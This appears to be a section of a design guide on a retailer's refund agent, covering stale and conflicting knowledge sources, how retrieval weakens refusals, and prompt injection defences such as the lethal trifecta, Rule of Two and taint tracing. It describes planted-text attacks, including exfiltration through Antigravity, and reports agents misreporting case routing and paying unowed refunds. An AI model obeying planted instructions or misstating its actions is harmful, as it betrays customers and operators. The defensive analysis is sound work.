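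*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies the same idea to more than money. Each budget has six ceilings, including limits on the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of computing. A ceiling can fall but never rise as work passes from one agent to the next, and whatever earlier agents have used counts against each sub-agent's limits. Muruaga proves that an agent further down the chain can therefore never affect more than the one above it. The proof covers only a single chain, so sub-agents that work in parallel still need to share one total or split the budget between them.

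## How the maturity of knowledge sources affects errors and refusals

Payment limits will not stop the refund agent from issuing a $60 refund that breaks the retailer's rules. The agent gets those rules from its knowledge sources, which in the draft design are a reviewed refund policy, a staff wiki that nobody owns, and the open web.

### What makes a source mature

There appears to be no agreed scale for the maturity of an agent's knowledge sources. *Baseline Risks*, a list from GovTech, the Singapore agency behind Khoo and colleagues' framework, includes false facts that an attacker plants in a knowledge base. It does not mention documents that are out of date or contradict each other, though GovTech does not present the list as exhaustive.

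The closest established standard is ISO/IEC 25012 (ISO, 2008), a data quality model that the International Organization for Standardization confirmed as current in 2025. The model has fifteen characteristics, such as completeness and consistency, and a companion standard (ISO, 2015) gives measures for them. Neither standard defines maturity levels. ISO designed the model for structured data, such as the rows of an order database. BSI's *Data quality model* lists text among the data types it covers, but consistency is much harder to measure in policy text than in a column of dates.

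The standard is still a useful starting point. A designer can judge maturity by seven properties, most of which correspond to an ISO characteristic, and can check all of them before building the agent.

| Property | What to check | Nearest ISO characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person is responsible for the content | None |
| Review date | Someone has recently confirmed the content and set a date for the next review | Currentness |
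| Coverage | The source has a rule for the cases the agent will meet | Completeness |
| Consistency | No two passages require incompatible actions | Consistency |
| Provenance | Each rule comes from someone with the authority to set it | Credibility |
| Access rights | The agent can read what it needs and nothing more | Confidentiality |
| Control of changes | Only approved people can edit, and the system records each edit | Traceability |

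Whether a source is mature enough depends on its use. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25012*, a summary of the standard, describes data as current when it is sufficiently up to date for the intended decision. A wiki that is a year out of date may be good enough for an employee who can ask a colleague, but not for an agent that pays out money.

The ISO model also includes accuracy, which nobody can check from the documents alone. A policy can have an owner, a recent review and no contradictions, and still give a rule that staff stopped following last year. The retailer can test for this by checking whether the policy leads to the same decisions that experienced staff made in 50 recent cases. This also shows which cases the policy doesn't cover.

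Here is how the refund agent's three sources compare.

| Property | Refund policy | Staff wiki | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | Nobody | Countless unrelated publishers |
| Review date | Reviewed this year | Shows only the last edit | Varies, often unknown |
| Coverage | Good, but no rule on partial refunds | Wide but patchy | Almost nothing on this retailer's rules |
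| Consistency | No known conflicts | Some pages contradict the policy | Poor |
| Provenance | The owner approved each rule | Shows who edited a page, not who set the rule | Varies |
| Access rights | The agent needs all of it | Includes notes about named customers | Public |
| Control of changes | Only the owner can publish | Any employee can edit | None |

Only the refund policy is mature enough for the agent to use when deciding refunds. A strength in one property doesn't make up for a weakness in another, so adding the ratings into one score would be a mistake. For example, a page with a clear owner and a complete record of edits will still cause wrong refunds if its rule has expired.

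### When a rule is out of date

Suppose the retailer used to refund damaged goods within 60 days and cut the limit to 30 days in January. The policy has the new limit, but a wiki page still has the old one. A customer reports a cracked $60 blender 45 days after delivery. The agent searches for the rule on damaged goods, and the wiki page matches the search as well as the policy does. If the model relies on the wiki page, it pays a refund that the retailer doesn't owe.

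The same error can recur in every similar case. If it affects 20 of 400 daily refunds, at $60 each, the retailer loses $1,200 a day, or $36,000 in 30 days. Each payment is under the $100 limit and the daily total looks normal, so the transaction limits won't reveal the problem. An outdated rule that is too strict may go unnoticed for even longer, because the agent turns customers away and no payment appears in the accounts.

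Better search doesn't necessarily prevent errors caused by outdated knowledge. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) describes an agent that has stored several answers for which team a player is on. All of them match the player's name, so a search by similarity doesn't favor the latest. Murshed also compared two ways of storing 892 facts that had changed over time, one of which kept every old version. Both returned the same top result for every test question. But when the results showed no dates, accuracy differed between the two stores by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 points for another. Old versions further down the list probably misled the models. If so, deleting outdated pages helps even when search already ranks the current one first.

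In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how readily models follow a single outdated document. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. They asked each question first without any document and then with an outdated one, and counted only the questions the model had answered correctly the first time.

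When given an outdated document with no instruction about it, a Qwen model gave up 37% of its correct answers and a Llama model gave up 30%. The rates rose to 75% and 66% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. Newer models are vulnerable too, since GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document. The four open models tested in all four fields followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. They could use documents well, but often could not tell which ones still applied.

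The higher rates are probably a better guide for the retailer, which has to tell its agent to follow the refund policy over whatever the model has learned about shops in general. The retailer is also worse off because its refund rule is private. The models in the experiment had already learned the right answer, but a model that has never seen the refund rule has nothing to compare an outdated version against.

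Putting a date on a document has surprisingly little effect on models' answers. For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document and question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, so that the guidance was valid on one date and out of date on the other. The answers barely changed. But when the prompt gave the date the guidance stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama 70B switched in 47 when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

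A wiki page marked "last edited March 2024" would therefore help the agent much less than one marked "applied until 31 December 2025, replaced by the refund policy". Ranking newer documents higher is a partial remedy. In four comparisons, it cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could favour the outdated document. For example, correcting a spelling mistake on a wiki page can make an old rule look new.

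Rewriting the knowledge source whenever a rule changes seems to work better than keeping old and new documents side by side. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems build customer-support agents from a company's documents and update them as the rules changed. One simulated company was an airline with more than 10,000 documents. Agents that searched the original documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on cases where a rule had changed than on cases with a new rule. For agents that used notes rewritten at each update, the gap was 3 to 7 points.

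A few outdated versions did little harm in that test. An agent that had every rule it needed resolved about seven in ten cases, but only about one in three once it also held six or more outdated versions. The researchers ran each combination of builder and design only once, and every agent used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the exact figures could differ with another model.

### When documents conflict

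If both the policy and the wiki page reach the model, it has to choose between 30 days and 60. Conflicts like this are common in large collections. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of general-knowledge questions, even when the question was clear. It also cites Hou and colleagues (2024), who found that leading models of the time often ignored such conflicts and answered with too much confidence.

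A model can also decline to answer when its sources conflict. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) copied documents, replaced some answers in the copies with false ones, and stored the copies alongside the originals. They asked 200 questions about the altered passages. With one search method, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 51.0%, and the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 32.0% to 42.5%. Only about 3% of its answers contained the false version. With another search method, accuracy fell less, from 66.5% to 61.0%.

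For the refund agent, declining would usually mean handing the case to staff, which costs $2 and does little harm. But the experiment probably understates the risk of conflicts. The researchers suggest that the model rarely repeated the false answers because they were implausible, whereas 30 days and 60 days are equally plausible refund windows. Results also vary widely with the kind of conflict. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested conflicts between text and a database of facts. A small model's score fell from 86 to 22 in one kind of conflict and to 76 in the other.

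Clear labels make conflicts between documents much easier to handle. In another part of their study, Devanathan and colleagues had AI systems build agents from several versions of the same small set of documents. Adding contradictory pages marked as drafts or archived did not lower accuracy, because either the AI systems read every page and discarded the old ones, or the agents compared the dates themselves. The researchers warn that real company documents often contradict each other without such labels.

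The retailer can look for contradictions before it builds anything. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a contradiction as two clauses that both apply to some situation but cannot both be satisfied in it. By this definition, a 30-day limit for kettles and a 60-day limit for furniture do not conflict. The search is difficult because there are so many pairs to compare. A collection of n clauses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a policy with 40 clauses and a wiki with 300 together have 57,630.

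The method first searches for clauses on the same subject, then has a language model read each promising pair along with the surrounding text. The surrounding text matters because an exception often comes in the sentence after its rule. Including it cut false alarms from 29 to 5 in one comparison. The researchers tested the method on two sets of workplace policies, in which they had planted contradictions, and on a set of contracts whose contradictions other researchers had already labelled. It scored between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect, on a measure that penalises both missed contradictions and false alarms. It also found five real contradictions, three in a university's regulations and two in the US Defense Department's personnel policies. Nobody knows how many it missed in those documents, so the five do not show how common contradictions are.

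Software can run a similar check whenever someone adds a document. Zahweh and colleagues had a language model compare each new passage with those already in the collection, and held back conflicting passages until a person chose between them. With a simulated person who always chose correctly, the false text reached the model for 18% of the affected questions, down from 85%. But the checker detected only 67% of real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. In the document test, it typically missed contradictions between passages that were identical except for one name or number, because it classed the difference as unimportant.

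A change from 60 days to 30 is this kind of difference. Instead of relying on the checker for such rules, the retailer can store the number once, as a setting that ordinary code reads when it checks the delivery date. The wiki page can then make the agent's explanation to the customer wrong, but it can't affect the decision to pay.

### When the source has no answer

A customer whose kettle arrived without its lid asks for a partial refund, but the refund policy has no rule for this. The agent should hand the case to staff, but a language model can easily produce a plausible refund amount instead.

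Missing clauses did more damage than any other documentation flaw that Devanathan and colleagues tested. They used 17 rules and 67 support cases to test agents built from five versions of the documents: one was complete, and the others had rules split across pages, missing clauses, outdated drafts or irrelevant pages. Deleting key clauses from just two rules lowered the success rate by a median of 15 percentage points. One deleted clause named the team that handles a certain type of request. Without it, the correct response was to leave the team blank or hand the case to a person, but agents from six of the seven builders failed every such case. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note, and told the customer that the team had received them.

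An immature source is most dangerous where the mature one has a gap. If an old wiki page suggests "20% back for missing parts", the agent may well treat that as the rule, because nothing in the policy contradicts it.

Models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know.

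| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives a wrong answer to about 12% of all questions, while one that answers half correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest gives a wrong answer to 2%. The test asks about general facts rather than gaps in a company's documents, so the rates won't carry over directly to the refund agent. But a high overall score can hide a strong tendency to guess, so a retailer choosing a model should test how it behaves when the policy has no answer.

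As a rough calculation, suppose that six cases in 100 fall outside the policy and the agent guesses in half of them. If one guess in ten leads to a wrong $60 refund, the expected loss is 18 cents per case, averaged over all cases. Handing all six to staff, at $2 each, would cost 12 cents per case. Writing the missing rule may cost the retailer even less.

Sometimes only an employee knows the missing rule. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to build customer-service agents from realistic business records and, in some tasks, a simulated client who knew requirements missing from the records. The best system's agents passed 23.9% of test conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference written by experts, partly because the AI systems asked the client almost nothing. The systems also had to work within budgets and sometimes with faulty software, so missing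 knowledge explains only part of the gap. The retailer should interview the staff who handle refunds now to learn what the documents leave out.

An agent may not apply a rule even when its knowledge source is complete. In the airline simulation, some ineligible customers politely asked for an exception, such as waiving a 72-hour cancellation rule. About nine in ten agents paid these customers money they were not owed, even when the agents had the rule. Most of the few that refused went through a checklist of conditions first. Mature sources reduce errors from wrong or missing rules, but the software still has to enforce the most important rules.

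### How retrieval can weaken refusals

AI developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Several studies have found that a model refuses these requests less often when it also receives documents, even harmless ones.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without documents. For each question, a search program found the five best-matching paragraphs in English Wikipedia, and the model was told to use only those. In 94.7% of cases, the paragraphs did not contain a harmful answer. The table shows how often five of the models gave unsafe answers without documents and with paragraphs the researchers had classed as safe.

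| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% |

Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe. Gemma's apparent improvement came partly from failing at the task, since it also declined 22% of harmless questions. In some unsafe answers, the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading the police. In others, it added material from its own training, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

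*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could decide whether to search. The tests used five small models, including GPT-4o-mini, and four sets of requests that a model should refuse because they were harmful or invited prejudice. On average, the models refused 87% of requests without outside sources, 66% with access to Wikipedia and 63% with access to the web. Safety reminders in the prompt reversed about two-fifths of the drop, raising the averages to 75% with Wikipedia and 72% with the web, though the paper concludes that such reminders fail to prevent it.

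Neither study established where the harmful content came from. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (May 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy gave eight open models 320 harmful requests together with real web pages. The pages ranged from warnings against the harmful act to material that would help with it. Another model scored each response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the agent fetched | Average harmfulness of its response |
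|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| An unrelated page | 1.72 |
| A relevant page that opposes the harmful act | 2.25 |
| A relevant page that helps with it | 2.91 |

Even pages arguing against the harmful act made responses 25% more harmful on average. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote one after reading a page on how fire wardens should evacuate a building. The page contained no threat, so the model must have drawn on its training. Harmful details were often missing from the other pages too. When the researchers hid the words that tied a page to the harmful topic, the models refused again. Nawal and colleagues think a relevant page activates related knowledge already in the model, which fits the finding that unrelated pages had no such effect.

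Harmfulness also depended on when and why the agent fetched the page. It averaged 2.66 when the agent fetched the page in response to the harmful request, but 2.44 when it had fetched the same page one turn earlier for a harmless reason. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a task it has already started.

The effect was much smaller in most of the larger commercial models. Pages that opposed the harmful act raised the score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. These models are all old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

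In *Before Retrieval Begins* (October 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy also examined an earlier step, the model's decision to fetch a page at all. They gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page and a tool for fetching it. Mistral 7B fetched the page for 8% of the requests and Mistral Nemo 12B for 90%. When asked only to summarise the same pages, every model fetched them at least 95% of the time. Replacing the harmful action in a request with a neutral one changed the fetching rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic.

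After fetching a page for a harmful request, models gave a harmful answer 74.5% of the time on average. This figure does not show how much harm the fetching added, because the researchers had chosen the page most helpful to each harmful act, and a model that fetches it may already be likely to comply.

In about a third of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Mistral 7B seldom fetched anything, but it gave harmful answers from its own knowledge to about 60% of all requests. Someone testing an agent therefore has to check both its replies and its tool calls.

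The seven main models in the October study had just 3 to 12 billion parameters, and their one tool could only read a page. Three commercial models also fetched pages far less often for harmful requests than for harmless ones, so that pattern is not limited to small models. But the study did not test tools that send messages or make payments, so it can't show whether the refund agent might write "I can't approve this" and pay anyway.

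### Company documents and the web

An agent's refusals can weaken even without web access. In the study by Yu and colleagues, most of the drop in refusals appeared with Wikipedia alone, and the web added only about three percentage points. An and colleagues also found the effect with a fixed collection of mostly harmless text. The effect seems to depend on whether a document concerns the same subject as the harmful request, and private documents can do that as easily as public ones.

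None of these studies used a company's internal documents, so we can only infer how strongly such documents affect refusals. A refund policy has little to do with most harmful requests, so it should rarely change whether the model refuses them. A chemical supplier's safety sheets or a bank's fraud manual are much closer to things a model should refuse to help with. For the retailer, the main concern would be a wiki page on how staff detect refund fraud, which could make the agent more willing to help someone plan it. The agent doesn't need that page to issue refunds, so the retailer can leave it out.

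The difference between a company source and the web is larger for errors. The retailer can correct its own pages, add end dates and control who edits them, but it can do none of this on the web, where a stranger can also plant text to mislead the agent.

### What an agent loses without a source

Removing a source is also risky, because retrieval often makes answers more accurate. Yu and colleagues had an evaluation model score answers to factual questions from 1 to 5. Letting the agent search Wikipedia raised the average score from 2.15 to 2.95 on questions based on Wikipedia. Access to the web raised the average from 3.30 to as much as 3.68 on questions based on web pages.

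Without documents, a model also relies on knowledge that may be out of date. Ahmed and colleagues found that all twelve of their models did almost perfectly on medical guidance that had changed long ago but worse on recent changes, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-4o scored 76%. The two sets had different questions, so some of the gap may be because one set was harder. A retailer that removed the refund policy from its agent's documents would have a worse problem, because the model would have to guess the rule from what other shops do.

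The retailer can use the 50 sample cases to check what each source contributes. If staff needed the web for none of them, the retailer loses little by removing it. If four depended on the wiki, perhaps because it has the only notes on how to claim against the courier, removing the whole wiki would leave the agent with four more kinds of case it can't handle.

### What to do with an immature source

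Repair is the best option when the source is small or when many cases depend on it. The retailer would appoint an owner, delete rules that no longer apply, resolve contradictions, and state when each remaining rule starts and stops applying. If the wiki has 300 pages and checking each takes ten minutes, the work takes 50 hours and costs $1,200 at $24 an hour, as much as the outdated 60-day rule would cost in a single day. But the retailer would have to repeat the work regularly, because a wiki without an owner soon becomes outdated again.

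Narrowing the source costs less. If only 12 wiki pages are relevant to refunds, someone can check them in two hours for $48, and the agent can search only those pages. The software should exclude the other pages from the search, because instructing the agent to ignore them would be a weaker safeguard. Narrowing can also make an agent cheaper to run. In one of Devanathan and colleagues' tests, an agent that received 43 mostly irrelevant pages with every request cost four times as much per case as one whose builder had filtered the pages.

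If the retailer can't repair a source in time, it can restrict the agent to drafting. The agent then proposes a decision and an employee makes the final one, which costs 40 cents per case on the earlier figures. This helps only if the employee knows the rule or can check it in another source. An employee who looks up the same outdated wiki page will approve the same wrong refund. The approval screen should therefore show the passage the agent relied on, with its owner and end date.

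Postponing the project makes sense when the retailer has no settled rule to write down. If two experienced employees decide many of the 50 sample cases differently, the main problem is inconsistent practice rather than the documents. The retailer has to agree on its rules first, because an agent would otherwise make arbitrary payments at high speed.

A mixture of these approaches is sensible for the refund agent. The retailer keeps its refund policy, adds a rule on partial refunds and the 12 checked wiki pages to it, and removes the web and the rest of the wiki from the agent's search. It also gives every rule a review date that the software can read. If nobody has confirmed a rule by that date, the agent can still draft refunds under it but can't pay them until the rule's owner has checked it.

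## Combinations of tools and sources that let an attacker in

An outdated wiki page can mislead the refund agent by accident, but someone can also mislead it on purpose by planting instructions in text it will read, which is called prompt injection. The harm depends on the agent's other permissions, so a designer has to assess tools and sources together.

### Why planted text works

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) traces the weakness to how models take in text. The software joins the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and any web pages into one sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably tell which instructions come from someone with authority to give them. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

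An attacker can reach an agent indirectly through a poisoned source, which is a page, document or record containing text planted for an agent to find. Willison describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page offering an integration guide contained hidden instructions. Google's Gemini model followed the instructions, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and sent them to a malicious site through a second agent that operated a browser.

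Vendors sell filters that try to detect planted text. Willison notes that vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Real attackers also learn from their failures. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences. In a separate competition with a $20,000 prize fund, 500 people defeated all 12. The test dates from October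 2025 and newer defences may do better, but a design is safer if it doesn't depend on them.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use planted text to make the agent fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

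Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves that two tools can be safe separately but leak data together, using a simplified agent that holds a user's account number and has to summarise an email. With only the inbox tool, the agent cannot send the number out. With only a tool for fetching web pages, it never reads an attacker's text. With both, text planted in an email can make the agent include the account number in a web request, a leak that checking each tool separately would miss.

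Designers can easily overlook a route by which data can leave the system. Willison points out that data can reach an outsider when an image loads or when the user clicks a link. A single tool can supply all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub's MCP server let an agent read public reports that anyone can file, read private code and publish proposed changes. When researchers reported attacks of this kind, vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data left. But a vendor can't do this for an organisation that connects tools from several suppliers.

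### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft, whereas planted text could also make the refund agent pay $90 that the retailer doesn't owe. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such actions. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session, which lasts as long as the model keeps the same context:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
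- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

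Willison welcomed the wider scope but soon added an objection, which he also posted on Hacker News (simonw, 2025). Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A (untrusted inputs) and C (the power to change things) as safe, yet an agent with both can do harm without any private data. For example, if the retailer had an agent that read product reviews and posted public replies, a planted review could make it insult customers in the retailer's name. In its text, Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most severe consequences, and warns that a person may approve a harmful action without reading it.

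The properties also overlap. A refund tool arguably gives an agent both B and C, because a payment system is a sensitive system and a payment changes state. An agent that reads customers' messages and pays refunds therefore has all three properties, however few tools it has.

Memory can also undermine the rule. Dongol's proofs assume that a new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text. If the refund agent saves a note based on one customer's message and reads it during another case, planted text can pass from one session to the next.

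### Tracing untrusted text on paper

Taint tracing finds such paths before anyone builds the agent. Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* defines it as a method for tracking how untrusted data moves through a system. IMDA recommends it for complex agents and refers readers to guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. The agency released the final version of that guidance in June 2026, and its measures are voluntary, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). A team can do the exercise with a diagram:

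1. Draw every source, tool and memory store, with an arrow for each flow of data.
2. Mark every input that an outsider can write to.
3. Mark everything the model produces after reading a marked input, since nobody can tell which parts the input influenced.
4. Follow the marked arrows to each action, and note what an attacker could achieve there.

In the draft design of the refund agent, the web and customers' messages clearly need marks. The order record may need one too, because although it looks internal, it may contain delivery notes that the customer typed. Dongol similarly notes that a calendar is not a trusted source if outsiders can send invitations to it.

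The staff wiki is harder to judge. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) examine a furniture retailer's service chatbot that can file returns. They consider the risk from internal documents low, assuming these don't include product reviews, partly because the company could find out which employee had planted the text. The refund agent's wiki deserves a mark if employees paste customers' emails into it.

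The table shows which actions the marked inputs can lead to, first in the draft design and then in a revised one. The revised agent has no web access or database tool. It can look up only the logged-in customer's orders and send only a fixed template to that customer's address on file.

| Path | What an attacker could do in the draft | What remains in the revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to email | Have customer records sent to a stranger | Nothing |
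| Web page to database tool | Change or erase customer records | Nothing |
| Customer's message to email | Obtain other customers' details, or send mail in the retailer's name | A template with the customer's own details |
| Customer's message to refund | Obtain up to $500 without being owed it | Up to $100 without staff approval, and never more than the price paid |
| Customer's message to handover note | Mislead the employee who reads it | The same |

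In the draft, a stranger who had never bought anything could reach every customer's data by planting one web page. The attack needed a combination of three permissions, which let the agent read the web page, retrieve the data from the database and send it out by email.

The template matters even though the message goes only to the customer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker can trick an honest customer into pasting planted text into a chat. If the model wrote the email itself, that text could make it add a link that passes the customer's details to the attacker. The software should therefore fill in the template's order number and amount from the order record and leave no field for the model to write in. Customers then no longer get personal replies, so the agent has to hand unusual questions to staff.

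### Customers' messages are still untrusted

The refund agent must read customers' messages to do its job, so the revised design still has all three of Meta's properties. Having staff approve all 400 daily refunds would cost $160 a day. The code that compares each refund with the order record can do much of the checking instead, and also make sure the money goes back to the original card.

Code can't confirm that the kettle is cracked, and text planted in a message or photo might lead the model to accept a claim it would otherwise reject. One dishonest customer gains little more from this than from a convincing lie. The larger danger is that customers can share a working message online, and it may work for everyone. The limits on total refunds per customer and per day then determine how much the retailer loses before someone notices.

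The retailer also needs to repeat the trace whenever it adds a tool. If the agent gained a tool for correcting the email address on file, a planted message could make it change the address to the attacker's and then send the template there. Sending mail only to the address on file would no longer keep the template from the attacker, even though the email tool itself had not changed.

### Designs that separate reading from acting

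Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current kinds of models, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

The action-selector pattern is the most restrictive. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results, so a poisoned page or tool output can't influence it. But the agent also can't reason about those results, and it may reject a legitimate request that the developers didn't foresee.

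In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. Text planted in that data can't add a call, but it can change a call's contents. Suppose an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. A poisoned calendar entry could alter the email's text, but it couldn't make the assistant send mail to anyone else. The fixed list also prevents the agent from changing its plan when a result is surprising. The code-then-execute pattern replaces the list with a program, which allows more complex plans, but planted text can still change a call's contents.

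Neither of these patterns protects against planted text in the user's own request. They would give the refund agent little protection if its model planned each case from the customer's message. A fixed procedure written by the retailer avoids this problem because the message cannot affect the order of the steps.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and can return only a constrained answer, such as yes or no. A second stage combines the answers. In a product recommender, a poisoned review could distort its own rating but not how the system treats other reviews. But someone has to choose the possible answers in advance, and some tasks can't be divided this way.

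The dual LLM pattern applies the same separation more widely. One model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools processes that text, and its output goes into a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, and ordinary software inserts the value when the call runs. Planted text can still control what the variable contains, so a drafted reply could include an attacker's words.

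Context minimisation guards against malicious instructions in the user's own message. The model turns the message into a query, and the software then removes the message before the model writes its answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for a quote on a car and tries to plant an instruction to offer a large discount. Removing the message removes that instruction, but it also removes any detail the query left out, which makes replies less responsive.

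They advise combining patterns, and two of the patterns suit the refund agent. A model without tools could read the message and photo, then fill in a form with an order number, an item, a reason from a short list, and yes or no for visible damage. The rest of the system would see only the form. Because the form has no free text, it can't pass on planted instructions, but it can still pass on a false answer. The listed reasons might not cover a kettle that arrived without its lid, so the form needs an "other" option that sends the case to staff.

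### How well such designs work

Evidence from 2026 is stronger on security than on usefulness. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compares nine defences on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Defences that only changed the text, such as by adding markers around outside content, left the agent about as useful as before but added almost no security. More secure defences caused long delays or blocked legitimate requests. Some defences were fast only because they refused so many requests. The comparison shows that stronger security generally makes an agent slower or less useful, but it doesn't rank the six patterns.

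Dongol's November 2026 study offers proofs instead of test scores. It compares each agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys planted text. The real agent counts as secure if it lets an attacker learn nothing about private data beyond what the reference agent would reveal. An assistant whose job is to send the user's calendar to anyone requesting a meeting can therefore pass, even if planted text triggers the message. It fails if planted text makes it add a password reset code, which the reference agent would never send.

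Dongol applied this standard to 25 small example agents and checked the proofs by computer. One general result concerns fences, Dongol's term for controls that withdraw tools during a run. An agent is secure whatever its plan if, as soon as it first reads untrusted content, the software permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could make it call. This holds when each planted instruction triggers a single call and the attacker sees only the content and order of the agent's messages. Any delay between reading an email and losing the sending tool could let the agent leak data.

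A fence of this kind would disable the refund agent, which starts every case by reading a customer's message and must be able to pay afterwards. Dongol's results on approvals are more useful to the retailer. When a user approved the next message without specifying what it was, planted text could cause a different message to be sent under that approval. Approving the exact message allowed only that message to be sent. An employee who approves a $150 refund should therefore approve that amount on that order, and the software should reject anything else.

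The proofs also show a weakness in the dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model with access to private notes can quote them in an answer that the planning model then sends without reading. Labels that mark data as private prevent this leak, but in Dongol's example they also block the legitimate reply.

These results cover only data leaks, so they apply to unowed refunds by analogy at best. They also don't measure usefulness, so a control that blocked every call would count as secure. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes judging defences that offer firm guarantees by how much autonomy they leave the agent. There appear to be no published figures from 2026 on how many tasks agents complete under each of the six patterns. The retailer could make a rough estimate by working through its 50 sample cases on paper and counting how many would still finish without staff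 under each one.

### One agent or several

The form splits the refund agent's work between a model that reads and a system that acts. The retailer could go further and build separate agents for messages, policy questions, payments and deliveries. IMDA notes that an organisation can then set each agent's tools and permissions separately. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it advises using several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent.

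Dividing permissions among agents helps only if one agent can't use another's. Suppose one agent reads customers' messages and looks up their orders, while another sends email. Each satisfies the Rule of Two on its own, but if the first can tell the second what to send and to whom, the pair has all three properties. The attack on Antigravity worked this way, with a browser agent sending out data that the main model had collected. A taint trace should therefore include messages between agents, and the designer should apply the Rule of Two to all the connected agents together.

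Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey research on how planted text spreads between agents. One compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others in ordinary messages. Shared memory can preserve those instructions after the exchange ends, which makes the damage harder to reverse. How far the instructions spread depends on which agents communicate and what they keep in shared memory. Jing, Hu and colleagues suggest that giving agents separate memories and privileges may be a more durable defence than filtering prompts.

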